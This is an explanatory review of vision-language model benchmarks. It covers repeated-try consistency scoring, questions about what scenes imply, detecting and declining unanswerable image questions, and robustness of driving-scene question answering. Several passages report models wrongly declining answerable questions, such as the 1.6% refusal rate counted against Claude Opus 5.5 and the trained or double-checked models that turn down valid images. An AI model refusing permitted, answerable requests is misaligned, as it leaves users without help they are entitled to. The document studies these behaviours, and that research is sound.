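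| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |

Averaged over many questions, raising the success rate to the fourth power overstates how often a model is right four times in a row, because the rate is only an estimate from six tries. For a question answered correctly in five of six tries, this method gives (5/6)⁴, or 48%, instead of 33%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but can have different images and answers. In one family, each picture shows coloured lettering, and the questions ask for the colours of the second letter of every word, the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant. Each of 18 models tried every question six times. A family's pass^4 is the probability that a model answers all four questions correctly four times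 each, calculated by multiplying the four questions' pass^4 values.

This measure is harsh. If a model always gets three questions in a family right and gets the fourth right five times out of six, its average accuracy is (1 + 1 + 1 + 5/6)/4 = 95.8%, but its chance of 16 right answers is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or one third.

### How Google chose the questions

A team at Google started from model failures that people had shared on social media and sorted them into 23 narrow skills. The team then wrote new questions, keeping only those on which at least one of five existing models made a mistake in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

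This produced 321 original questions. The team then wrote variants of these questions that at least one model also got wrong, completing 315 families, each made up of an original and its variants. Four people answered each original question without tools, and the team dropped 64 families because fewer than three people answered the original correctly. An audit for ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers removed another 115, leaving 136.

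Of these families, 79 include images and 57 are text only, so the overall scores only partly measure vision. The most relevant groups are the 51 vision families, which cover counting, colours, printed text, charts and arrows, and the 27 spatial families, where scenes may also be described in words.

### Accuracy on single tries and whole families

GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of single tries correct and a score of 92.4% for whole families. The table shows ten of the 18 models at their highest tested reasoning effort. The last four columns give family pass^4.

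| Model | Single tries | All families | Mathematics and symbols | Spatial | Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
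| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 46.4% | 42.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 9.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 5.7% | 4.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries. The gap grows to 29.4 points on families because a small error rate adds up over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its tries. The team counted these refusals as failures, and they account for 4.4 points of the gap on families.

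The leading models differ most on vision. Among the nine best, vision scores range from 62.4% to 90.2% and spatial scores from 71.6% to 90.1%. The spatial scores are imprecise because each family counts for almost four percentage points. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the 95% confidence interval on spatial families is about 78% to 100%.

A low family score can come from questions that a model never gets right or from questions that it gets right only sometimes. On average across the models, each kind of question accounts for about half of the shortfall. GPT-6.2 Astra is an exception because its results hardly vary from try to try. It gets 97.9% of single questions right at least once in four tries (pass@4) and 97.5% right all four times (pass^4). It fails about 11 of the 544 questions almost every time and gets nearly all the others right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 is much less consistent, at 94.2%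 and 87.8%.

Kelly and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability. They point out that these models nearly always get at least one right answer in a family. But a model gets full marks for a family on this measure if it is right on three of six tries at one question, even if it fails the other three questions every time. The 11 questions that GPT-6.2 Astra keeps getting wrong look more like things it can't do, at least with those pictures or wordings.

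Failures seem to depend more on the particular question than on the skill it tests. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 failures in 108 tries, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined. A faulty reference answer could produce this pattern, although this family had passed the audit.

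### What the models get wrong

Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the 5,552 wrong answers by cause, using one example for each combination of question and model. It attributed 73% to visual perception. Mistakes about a position, direction or path made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounts 23%. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting and chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

The answer was close, either off by one or wrong in a single element, in 40% of the cases by the first model's labels and 32% by the second's. In 16%, the mistake involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapped another, such as a key in a bunch.

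These shares reflect the errors of weak models more than those of strong ones. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite produced a third of all the wrong answers, while the top five models together produced only 9%. We therefore can't assume that position errors make up 31% of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors.

More reasoning reduces some kinds of error much more than others. Each cell below gives the family score at low effort, then at the highest effort tested.

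| Model | Mathematics and symbols | Spatial | Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% → 98.3% | 72.3% → 90.1% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% → 97.5% | 67.9% → 73.1% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8% → 75.2% | 50.8% → 55.8% | 51.9% → 51.5% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% → 93.3% | 50.4% → 62.4% | 62.1% → 47.9% |

With more reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42.4 points on mathematics and 3.1 on vision, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen did worse on vision. Averaged over all 18 models, extra effort added 1.9 points on counting. This agrees with the ActiveVision result, where a large increase in reasoning helped very little. Gains on spatial questions fell between those on counting and mathematics, at 13.1 points for questions about how objects are arranged and 18.7 for questions about tracking an object through a series of moves. Presumably a model that has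 the starting positions can work out the rest in steps, but more reasoning doesn't fix an initial miscount.

### How far to trust these numbers

GPT-6.2 Astra would probably score higher than 97.8% on ordinary questions of the same kinds, because the team kept only questions that some model had failed. The selection also makes progress look faster than it was, because it puts the models used to choose the questions at a disadvantage. GPT-5.5, one of those models, scored 51.7% on families, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team didn't use, scored only 54.2%, so most of the rise to GPT-6 Astra's 83.4% is probably real. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the team had finished collecting questions.

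The human scores suggest that these questions are not trivial for people. Individual raters answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions correctly, below GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% on the full set. The human score is also inflated, because the team had already removed questions that fewer than three of four raters solved. On all 315 candidate questions, people scored 80.3%.

Nobody measured a human family score, since each rater answered each original question once and never saw the variants. A rough calculation puts it between 21% and 68% for a person who is right 90.8% of the time. The low figure assumes that all 16 answers are independent (0.908¹⁶). The high figure assumes that the person always repeats their first answer to a question, so only the four different questions matter (0.908⁴). The best models may therefore be more consistent than a person on this test as a whole.

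People and models fail on different things. Among the candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and symbols (76%). On the original questions that remained, models did better on mathematics (98%) than on vision (83%). People found logical deduction hardest, although models almost always get it right. Counting and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people. A model can therefore score higher than people overall and still do worse on some vision tasks. Many of the images came from Google's own image generator, so results may differ for ordinary photographs.

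### The same question in other words

*Geo3DVQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about aerial images, isolates the effect of a question's wording better than *Humanity's First Exam*, whose variants can also change the picture and the answer. GPT-4 rewrote every question, and a manual check of about 100 confirmed that the meaning and the correct answer had stayed the same. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned for this benchmark had scored highest on the original questions, but it lost about nine points overall on the rewritten ones. Fine-tuning can tie a model to the phrasing of its training questions, so a general model might lose less.

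Rewording a spatial question doesn't seem to change how a model reaches its answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces a model's internal vectors at the text tokens to see whether the answer follows those vectors or the visual tokens. For "Where is the A in relation to the B?", the answer followed the text tokens in 98.0% of cases with artificial images and 92.9% with natural ones. For "State the position of the A relative to the B", the figures were 86.5% and 93.7%. Format mattered more for recognition questions, where switching from multiple choice to an open answer changed the main route to the answer. A model may still answer a reworded question differently even if it uses the same route, and the study doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

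The form of the picture can matter far more than the wording. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested three VLMs on copying 15-by-15 grids from images, with each grid shown once as dots and hash signs and once as empty and filled squares. With squares, the models' score for finding the filled cells was 34 to 54 points lower, and they got 60% to 73% of all cells right. On a grid that is one third full, marking every cell empty would get 67% right. The models apparently relied on their ability to read text, which doesn't help with plain squares.

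Models can also respond wrongly to changes in a picture or question, and *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) gives examples. A model estimated a person's speed at 0.43 metres per second, but its estimate rose to 5.7 when the picture was mirrored and 24.7, or 89 kilometres an hour, when it was upside down. Neither change should have affected the estimate. In another case, adding the word "NOT" to a question reversed its meaning, but the answer stayed the same. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

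Agreement between a model's answers doesn't show that they are correct either. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026) tested specialised spatial models on estimating distances in scenes photographed from several positions. Their estimates could agree across views and still be systematically wrong, and they fell into a narrower range than those of a network built to measure depth. A model that answered "two metres" to every question would be perfectly consistent. Asking a model twice catches errors that vary between answers, but it would miss most of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors on *Humanity's First Exam*.

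### What a scene implies

On questions where the answer isn't directly visible, the leading models do much worse. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 such questions, 288 about images and 234 about videos. Reviewers rejected a question if an enlarged crop would make its answer obvious, if it required expert knowledge, or if they disagreed about the answer. Of the 3,466 questions people wrote for the benchmark, 15% passed three rounds of review. Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 checks that each answer contains every required point.

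GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, the best of 25 models, and people scored 93.1%. A newer ranking by Scale Labs puts Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%, but each score has a margin of error of about four points, so it is uncertain which of the two models is better. On the 176 questions about physical and spatial logic, GPT-6 Astra again scored 53.6%, and people scored 94.9%.

The answers are hard to guess. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, and it answered only four questions correctly on all three tries. But in that run the model was told to say when information was missing and not to guess, so a model that was free to guess might have scored somewhat higher.

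One question is whether the letter T in a shop's "WAL-MART" sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered yes because the two line up in the photograph, but the stop sign isn't directly below the letter. In another picture, a diver is swimming to the right, with a black fish behind the diver, to the left. GPT-6 Astra incorrectly answered that the diver could see the fish.

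Claude Opus 5 attributed 9% of all failures to errors like the one with the falling letter, where a model mistakes overlap in the picture for alignment in space. This label is less reliable than those in *Humanity's First Exam*, because the labelling model saw the texts but not the images. But an experiment with coding agents, which can crop and enlarge images, supports it. On 388 of the questions, the agents raised scores by 4.9 to 20.5 points, and GPT-6 Astra reached the highest score, 59.3%. Most other kinds of perceptual error fell by about a fifth, but errors of this kind only went from 102 to 101, since an enlarged crop still shows the two objects in line.

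The best overall model isn't the best on every skill. On 27 questions about what a person or object can reach, GPT-6 Astra got 6 right (22%) at its highest effort and Claude Opus 5.5 got 16 right (59%). With so few questions the percentages are rough, but the gap is large.

Some reference answers are debatable. One question asks whether two more books would fit on a shelf in front of a light blue book, before the separator. The reference answer is yes, because someone could push the other books along and stand them upright. According to Elorian, which built the benchmark with Scale AI, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said on all three tries that there wasn't enough space. That answer is reasonable if the books stay where they are. The human score of 93.1% comes from twenty annotators, who may interpret such questions much as the people who wrote them do. Guo and colleagues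 acknowledge that a narrow group of people can agree on an inference that others wouldn't make. Still, a few debatable questions can't explain a gap of almost 40 points.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on *Humanity's First Exam* but only 53.6% on Guo and colleagues' benchmark, although both are meant to test things that people find easy. Video isn't the main reason, since the model scored only 55.6% on the second benchmark's still images. The gap is more striking because Google kept questions for *Humanity's First Exam* that models had failed, while Guo and colleagues describe no such filter. The most likely explanation is that *Humanity's First Exam* mostly asks what is in the picture or text, while Guo and colleagues reject questions that a closer look would settle.

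### Checking furniture against the manual

Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test is closer to a practical job. A model sees a photograph of wrongly assembled IKEA furniture and must find the mistake by working out the furniture's three-dimensional structure and comparing it with the instructions. The best model in November 2025 found 28% of the mistakes, and GPT-6 Astra found about 80% in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

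DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率* reports a test of 60 photographs, so GPT-6 Astra's 80% score is 48 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 88%. The interval for 28% is about 18% to 41%, so the improvement from 28% to 80% is too large to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra typically takes about three minutes per photograph, which is fine for checking a finished shelf but too slow for guiding someone who is building it. All 60 photographs show furniture with a mistake, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would report a mistake in correctly built furniture.

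## Recognising when the image does not support an answer

Nearly every question in a typical VQA test has an answer. Real questions often don't. Suppose someone asks a VLM, "When does this milk expire?" The image can fail to support an answer in four ways:

- It is missing, for example because an upload failed.
- It is unrelated, such as a photograph of a dog.
- It shows the date, but too dark or blurred to read.
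- It is a sharp photograph of the carton, taken from a side that doesn't carry the date.

The model should decline in all four cases, but some are much harder to detect than others. A simple program can recognise a black image from its pixels, but a model has to search a sharp photograph for the date to find that it is missing.

### Questions from blind people

Unanswerable questions are common in real use. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) released more than 31,000 questions that blind people had asked aloud about photographs they had taken with a phone. Many of the photographs were poor, and 28% of the questions were unanswerable, according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021).

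VizWiz is now eight years old and recent scores for the leading models are hard to find, so newer tests are more informative about current models. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (2026) used VizWiz to test how well small models mark the part of a photograph that supports the answer. The regions they marked overlapped fairly little with the correct ones.

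### Clear photographs that lack the answer

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces VAD-R, a test built from unedited photographs. Half of its 300 test questions are unanswerable, mostly because the relevant detail is too small or hidden. The researchers also removed questions whose wording revealed whether they were answerable. In an older test, MM-UPD, a classifier that never saw the images could predict with 90% accuracy whether a question was answerable.

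The models received each question in two prompts, one containing only the question and the other asking, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, question only | Same, asked to judge | Answerable questions declined, question only | Same, asked to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 2.6% | 23.2% |
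| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 0% | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 3.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 0% | 6.7% |

Given only the question, these models answered more than three quarters of the unanswerable questions. The three commercial models are among their makers' smaller ones, so the flagship models may do better. A human check confirmed 93 of 100 annotations, so faulty labels can't explain the result. The type of question also mattered. Qwen3.8-27B declined 16 of 24 unanswerable questions about location, but only 4 of 63 about counting.

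The models seem to have the information they need to decline to answer. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vectors separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an F1 score of about 92%, even when the prompt contained only the question. A probe alone doesn't show that a model can use a signal, but *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) found a similar signal in other open models and showed that strengthening or weakening it made them decline more or less often.

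One test uses pairs of simulated videos. In one version the outcome is visible, and in the other a wall hides it or the video stops too early. The test also includes faulty questions, and the typical model detected those about four times as often as it detected missing visual evidence.

When prompted to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 83% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30%. It wrongly declined only 4.2% of the answerable ones, up from 1.5%. This increase in wrongly declined questions is much smaller than in VAD-R, perhaps because the simulated scenes leave less room for doubt.

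### Why ordinary training doesn't teach declining

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, from October 2026, traces the problem to the training loss. For each training example, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A model that ignores the image does best by giving each answer the probability with which it follows that question in the training data. A model that reads the image perfectly always gives the right answer a probability of 1, so its loss is zero. Here are three made-up questions:

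| Question | Answer probabilities without the image | Average loss, ignoring the image | Average loss, reading it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the cup left or right of the plate? | left 0.50, right 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| What colour is the hydrant? | red 0.90, yellow 0.10 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Is the sky above or below the road? | above 0.99, below 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 |

For the hydrant, the loss is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33. In general, the difference between the two models is

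$$L_{\text{ignore}} - L_{\text{read}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

which is the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, training has little reason to prefer the model that looks.

Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the training loss does not depend on how a model handles them. The paper suggests that the model answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, which could explain why the medical findings that models invent lean towards disease.

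The missing examples probably matter more than the small difference in loss. A model that read every valid image perfectly would still have learned nothing about blank ones. In one of the paper's experiments, further training on valid images alone raised the share of invalid images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B treated as valid evidence from 44.7% to 96.4%.

### Training a model to decline

The paper's method, TIDE, has two stages. The idea behind the first is to compare the correct image $v_0$ with wrong images for the same question $q$ and answer $a$:

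$$L_1 = -\ln \frac{p(a \mid q, v_0)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} p(a \mid q, v_k)}$$

With five images, a model that ignores them gives the answer the same probability with each one, so its loss is ln 5, or 1.61. A model can lower this loss only by using the image. In practice, the team trained a simpler comparison between the vectors for the question and the images. When they tried the formula itself, the mirage rate hardly changed, so the theory doesn't directly explain the results.

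The second stage shows each question four times. A question about a chest X-ray, for instance, comes with the correct X-ray, a black image, another patient's X-ray and an image of a different kind, such as a scanned document. The model learns to answer the first and decline the others:

$$L_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(L_{\text{valid}} + L_{\text{blank}} + L_{\text{same kind}} + L_{\text{other kind}})$$

The team applied TIDE to ten open models. Before training, they produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid images, and afterwards for 2.9% to 18.1%. These are the averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

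| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirages, blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages, image of another kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Valid images declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

As the last row shows, the method also makes models decline to answer on some valid images, and how often this happens is hard to predict. With the same settings, the four runs declined on between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images. One run of InternVL3-8B declined on 44.3%, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The mirage rates are probably too high both before and after training, because people confirmed only about 60% of the cases that the automatic judge labelled as mirages.

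Training a model to decline one kind of invalid image doesn't teach it to decline the others. When trained only on valid and blank images, the model declined every blank image but treated 91.6% of wrong images as valid. Training carried over somewhat to degraded images. A version trained only with the second stage declined 22.2% of valid images when they were sharp and 74.8% when they were heavily blurred.

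Unlike TIDE, a method by He and Chen trains on relevant photographs that lack the fact in question. It makes the model choose between answering and declining before it writes anything else. On VAD-R, their 3-billion-parameter model declined 86.0% of unanswerable questions and answered 86.7% of the others. But on UNK-VQA, an older test with altered images and questions, it made the right choice only 55.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before training. It had apparently learned to recognise mainly the kind of missing information it saw in training.

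### Checking from outside and inside

Miah and colleagues check the input without changing the VLM. A separate CLIP encoder compares the question with every patch of the image, layer by layer. If the image is relevant, some patches should match the question increasingly well in the later layers. A simple pixel test detects blank images. The full system also asks the VLM whether the image fits the question and combines all the signals in a trained classifier. It adds about 6% to the response time.

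Their mirage rates are shares of all inputs, but only three quarters of the inputs were invalid. Their reported rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 VLMs therefore mean that the models answered 76% to 100% of the invalid inputs. The next table converts their other results in the same way.

| Model | Invalid inputs accepted when the model judges the image itself | Same, with the full system |
| --- | --- | --- |
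| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13% | 9% |

The CLIP check let through 10% when used alone. Its main weakness is with wrong images of the same kind as the correct one. On chest X-rays from ReXVQA, it was no better than chance at telling the correct X-ray from another. It also measures only relevance, so a photograph of the wrong side of the milk carton would probably pass.

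*Mirage Probes* searches a model's internal vectors for signs that an answer doesn't depend on the image. The researchers reworded each question several times and compared the model's responses with and without the image. They labelled a response a mirage if the answer was the same both times and the wording was similar, and grounded if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. They then used linear probes to predict the label from the vectors produced with the image present.

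On three tests in the main comparison, these probes were right 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 57% to 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B, against 50% by chance. Probes on the difference between the vectors with and without the image reached 71% to 97%, but this is weaker evidence than the scores suggest because the labels also came from comparing those two conditions. A model may also give the same answer in both conditions because it guessed correctly without the image and used the image when it was available.

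Access to a model's internals helps, where it is available. Miah and colleagues tested how well another probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B could separate relevant images from irrelevant ones. Given one of each, the probe would rank the relevant image higher about 90% of the time, compared with 83% for the CLIP score.

A detector can only block an answer, whereas training can also change it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compared TIDE with a detector based on SigLIP, again on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both had a mirage rate of 6.0%. The detector rejected slightly fewer valid images (25.8% against 29.2% for TIDE), but the trained model answered correctly on more of them (45.4% against 38.4%).

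### Teaching a model which part it can see

In *Learning to Look*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to report which part of an image it had received. They cut out a rectangle and gave the model only those pixels, but kept their position codes from the full image. The model had to draw a box showing where the rectangle belonged. The overlap between its box and the correct one rose from 0.18 before training to 0.74 afterwards, where 1 is a perfect match.

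The team then asked 10,752 questions of the form "Does this image contain a dog?" They repeated the questions with the visual tokens replaced by empty placeholders, and again with the wrong image.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | "Yes" with no image | "Yes" with the correct image | "Yes" with the wrong image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.5% | 93.3% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.2% | 94.9% | 17.0% |
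| With the visible-region task | 0.8% | 94.1% | 15.1% |
| Same task, without the original position codes | 5.7% | 92.6% | 15.0% |

The second row supports the argument about ordinary training, because training on 46,000 normal examples made the model much more likely to claim that it saw something in an empty input. The original model rarely made this mistake, so the visible-region task mainly prevents damage from ordinary training. Most of the benefit also appeared without the position codes, so the model may not need position information. The task made little difference when the model was given the wrong image. Gemma 4 12B, which the study tested without this training, answered "yes" to 42.9% of the questions with no image.

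### Does confidence fall with the evidence?

A model that rarely declines to answer could still be useful if it gave low confidence when the evidence was poor. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If blur lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 50% but its average confidence only from 90% to 85%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 points to 35. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes earlier research in which calibration got worse as images became more corrupted, and the models stayed overconfident.

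Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and treated low-confidence answers as refusals, using the cutoff that worked best on each test. This caught 76.6% of the unanswerable questions about long documents but only 5.5% of those based on science and medical exams, where the model was about equally confident whether or not a question had an answer.

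The team also tried a prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers and asked for step-by-step reasoning. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of exam questions when the question itself was faulty, 43.3% when the image was blurred, darkened or partly covered, and 26.2% when the relevant part of the image was masked or cropped out. When some of the image remains, the model tends to answer from what it can still see. Each figure is based on 60 to 80 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has since been replaced.

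Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence may not tie that confidence to the image. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), varying parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning left its stated confidence in its vision almost unchanged in 64% to 73% of cases before calibration training and 70% to 79% afterward.

### The cost of declining too often

A model can avoid unsupported answers by declining more questions, but it becomes less useful if it also declines questions it could answer. When Madhusudhan and colleagues added a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the first one's answers, the system declined 82.9% of the unanswerable exam questions, up from 1.2%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. Models also differ in how readily they decline. On *VB* (2026), a test about what is visible in an image, GPT-5 declined 78 of 300 questions and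 Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 14.

How much caution is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If 280 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, as in VizWiz, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates from VAD-R imply that having the model first judge whether it can answer would prevent about 208 unsupported answers. It would also make the model decline about 148 more answerable questions, which is probably worthwhile for a blind person checking a medicine label. If only 20 of the 1,000 questions are unanswerable, the same change would prevent about 15 unsupported answers and make the model decline about 202 more answerable questions.

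## Driving, robots and computer screens

A person who reads a wrong answer about a picture can ignore it. When a machine acts on the answer, an error of position becomes a movement or a click. The formula that turns a pixel in a depth map into a position also gives the size of the movement error. If a model's point is off by $\Delta u$ pixels and the target is at depth $Z$, the sideways error is

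$$\Delta X = \frac{\Delta u\,Z}{f}$$

For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10-pixel error in locating a cup half a metre away puts a robot's gripper 5 millimetres off target. At 40 metres, the same pixel error is 40 centimetres, enough to place a traffic cone on the wrong side of a lane line. A computer screen has no depth, but a click 10 pixels off can land on the next button.

### Driving questions with the camera off

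*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a test with 20,498 questions about road scenes. The questions cover what other road users are doing, what they will do next and what the car should do. Twelve VLMs answered them with clean images, with images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a failed camera, and with a black image. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how another road user is moving, which have three options, so guessing gives about 33%.

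| Who answered | Clean image | Black image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 93.3% | not tested |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o did no better with the image than without it. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed, so its 50% score suggests that this answer was right about half the time. If so, GPT-4o scored only nine points higher than a model that always gives the same answer. The two models that scored well below 33% may have declined to choose when they saw a black image, which would be the better behaviour.

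The black image doesn't remove all the spatial information, because the questions name the camera and give the object's pixel coordinates. A model can often guess how a car is moving from its position in the image. Some of GPT-4o's errors with clean images came from using the wrong frame of reference. In one case, a pedestrian was walking towards the left side of the picture, and the model answered "turn left" instead of judging the movement relative to the pedestrian's own heading.

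The problem was even harder to detect with open questions. Another language model graded these answers, and GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score when the image was black. Advice such as keeping a safe distance is sensible on almost any road, so rewarding sensible advice doesn't test whether the model used the image.

Damage to the images lowered people's accuracy noticeably but hardly affected most of the models. But when the prompt named the damage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, by up to 14 points. Xie and colleagues found that models then replied more often that they couldn't tell. Such replies lower the accuracy score, although they may be what a driver would want.

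The models DriveBench tested are now old. Three studies from October and November 2026 use newer models, nearly all of them open and with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Models this small are of interest because a car has limited computing power and little time to answer. The results don't show how the leading commercial models of late 2026 would perform.

### Changed weather and negated questions

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models yes/no questions from the driver's standpoint, such as whether to turn on the headlights. They then used software to add fog, rain or snow to clear scenes without changing the layout. On average, the models changed their answer in 29.2% of cases, ranging from 13.4% for Moondream 2B to 39.3% for PaliGemma 3B.

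The right figure is hard to determine because snow changes whether a driver should slow down but not whether there is a traffic light. Moondream's low figure is suspicious mainly because the model answered only 36.6% of the questions about clear daytime scenes correctly. This is apparently because it recommends precautions whether or not the weather calls for them.

The models failed more clearly on negation. On negated versions of the weather questions, five of the six models scored between 36.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 73.4%, but only 56.8% on negated questions about junctions. Developers can avoid this problem in a car's own queries by always wording them positively, but they can't control how passengers phrase questions.

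The study also asked about junctions in scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, including whether a vehicle or pedestrian was to the left, to the right or ahead. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored highest with 78.8% over all these junction questions, which sounds respectable. It was right on 51.3% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 88.0% of those whose answer was "no". If $p$ is the share of "yes" questions, then

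$$51.3\,p + 88.0\,(1 - p) = 78.8$$

which gives $p \approx 0.25$. A program that always answered "no" would therefore score about 75%, more than any of the other five models. If "yes" and "no" questions counted equally, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would score 69.7% and InternVL3-8B 70.2%.

When Gangisetty and colleagues also replaced the images with blank ones, the models often still gave confident driving recommendations. With the images present, some wrong explanations cited wet roads or blocked views that weren't in the scene. However, a program derived the reference answers from existing labels, so some answers about what a driver "should" do rest on a rule that a careful driver might dispute.

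### Glare, fog and a covered lens

Real cameras usually fail by degrees. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, added glare, fog, motion blur and smeared patches on the lens to images from four driving tests. One of their five models was NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, which is designed to plan a car's path and can also answer questions. These are the accuracies on 1,117 nuScenes questions about objects, counts and directions:

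| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Covered lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% |

Glare hurt performance the most overall. DriveFusionQA-4B, which had extra training on driving questions, did slightly better on damaged images than on clean ones. On questions from French driving theory tests, no kind of damage changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. This could mean that the models could still make out enough of the images, or that they were answering mostly from knowledge of the rules.

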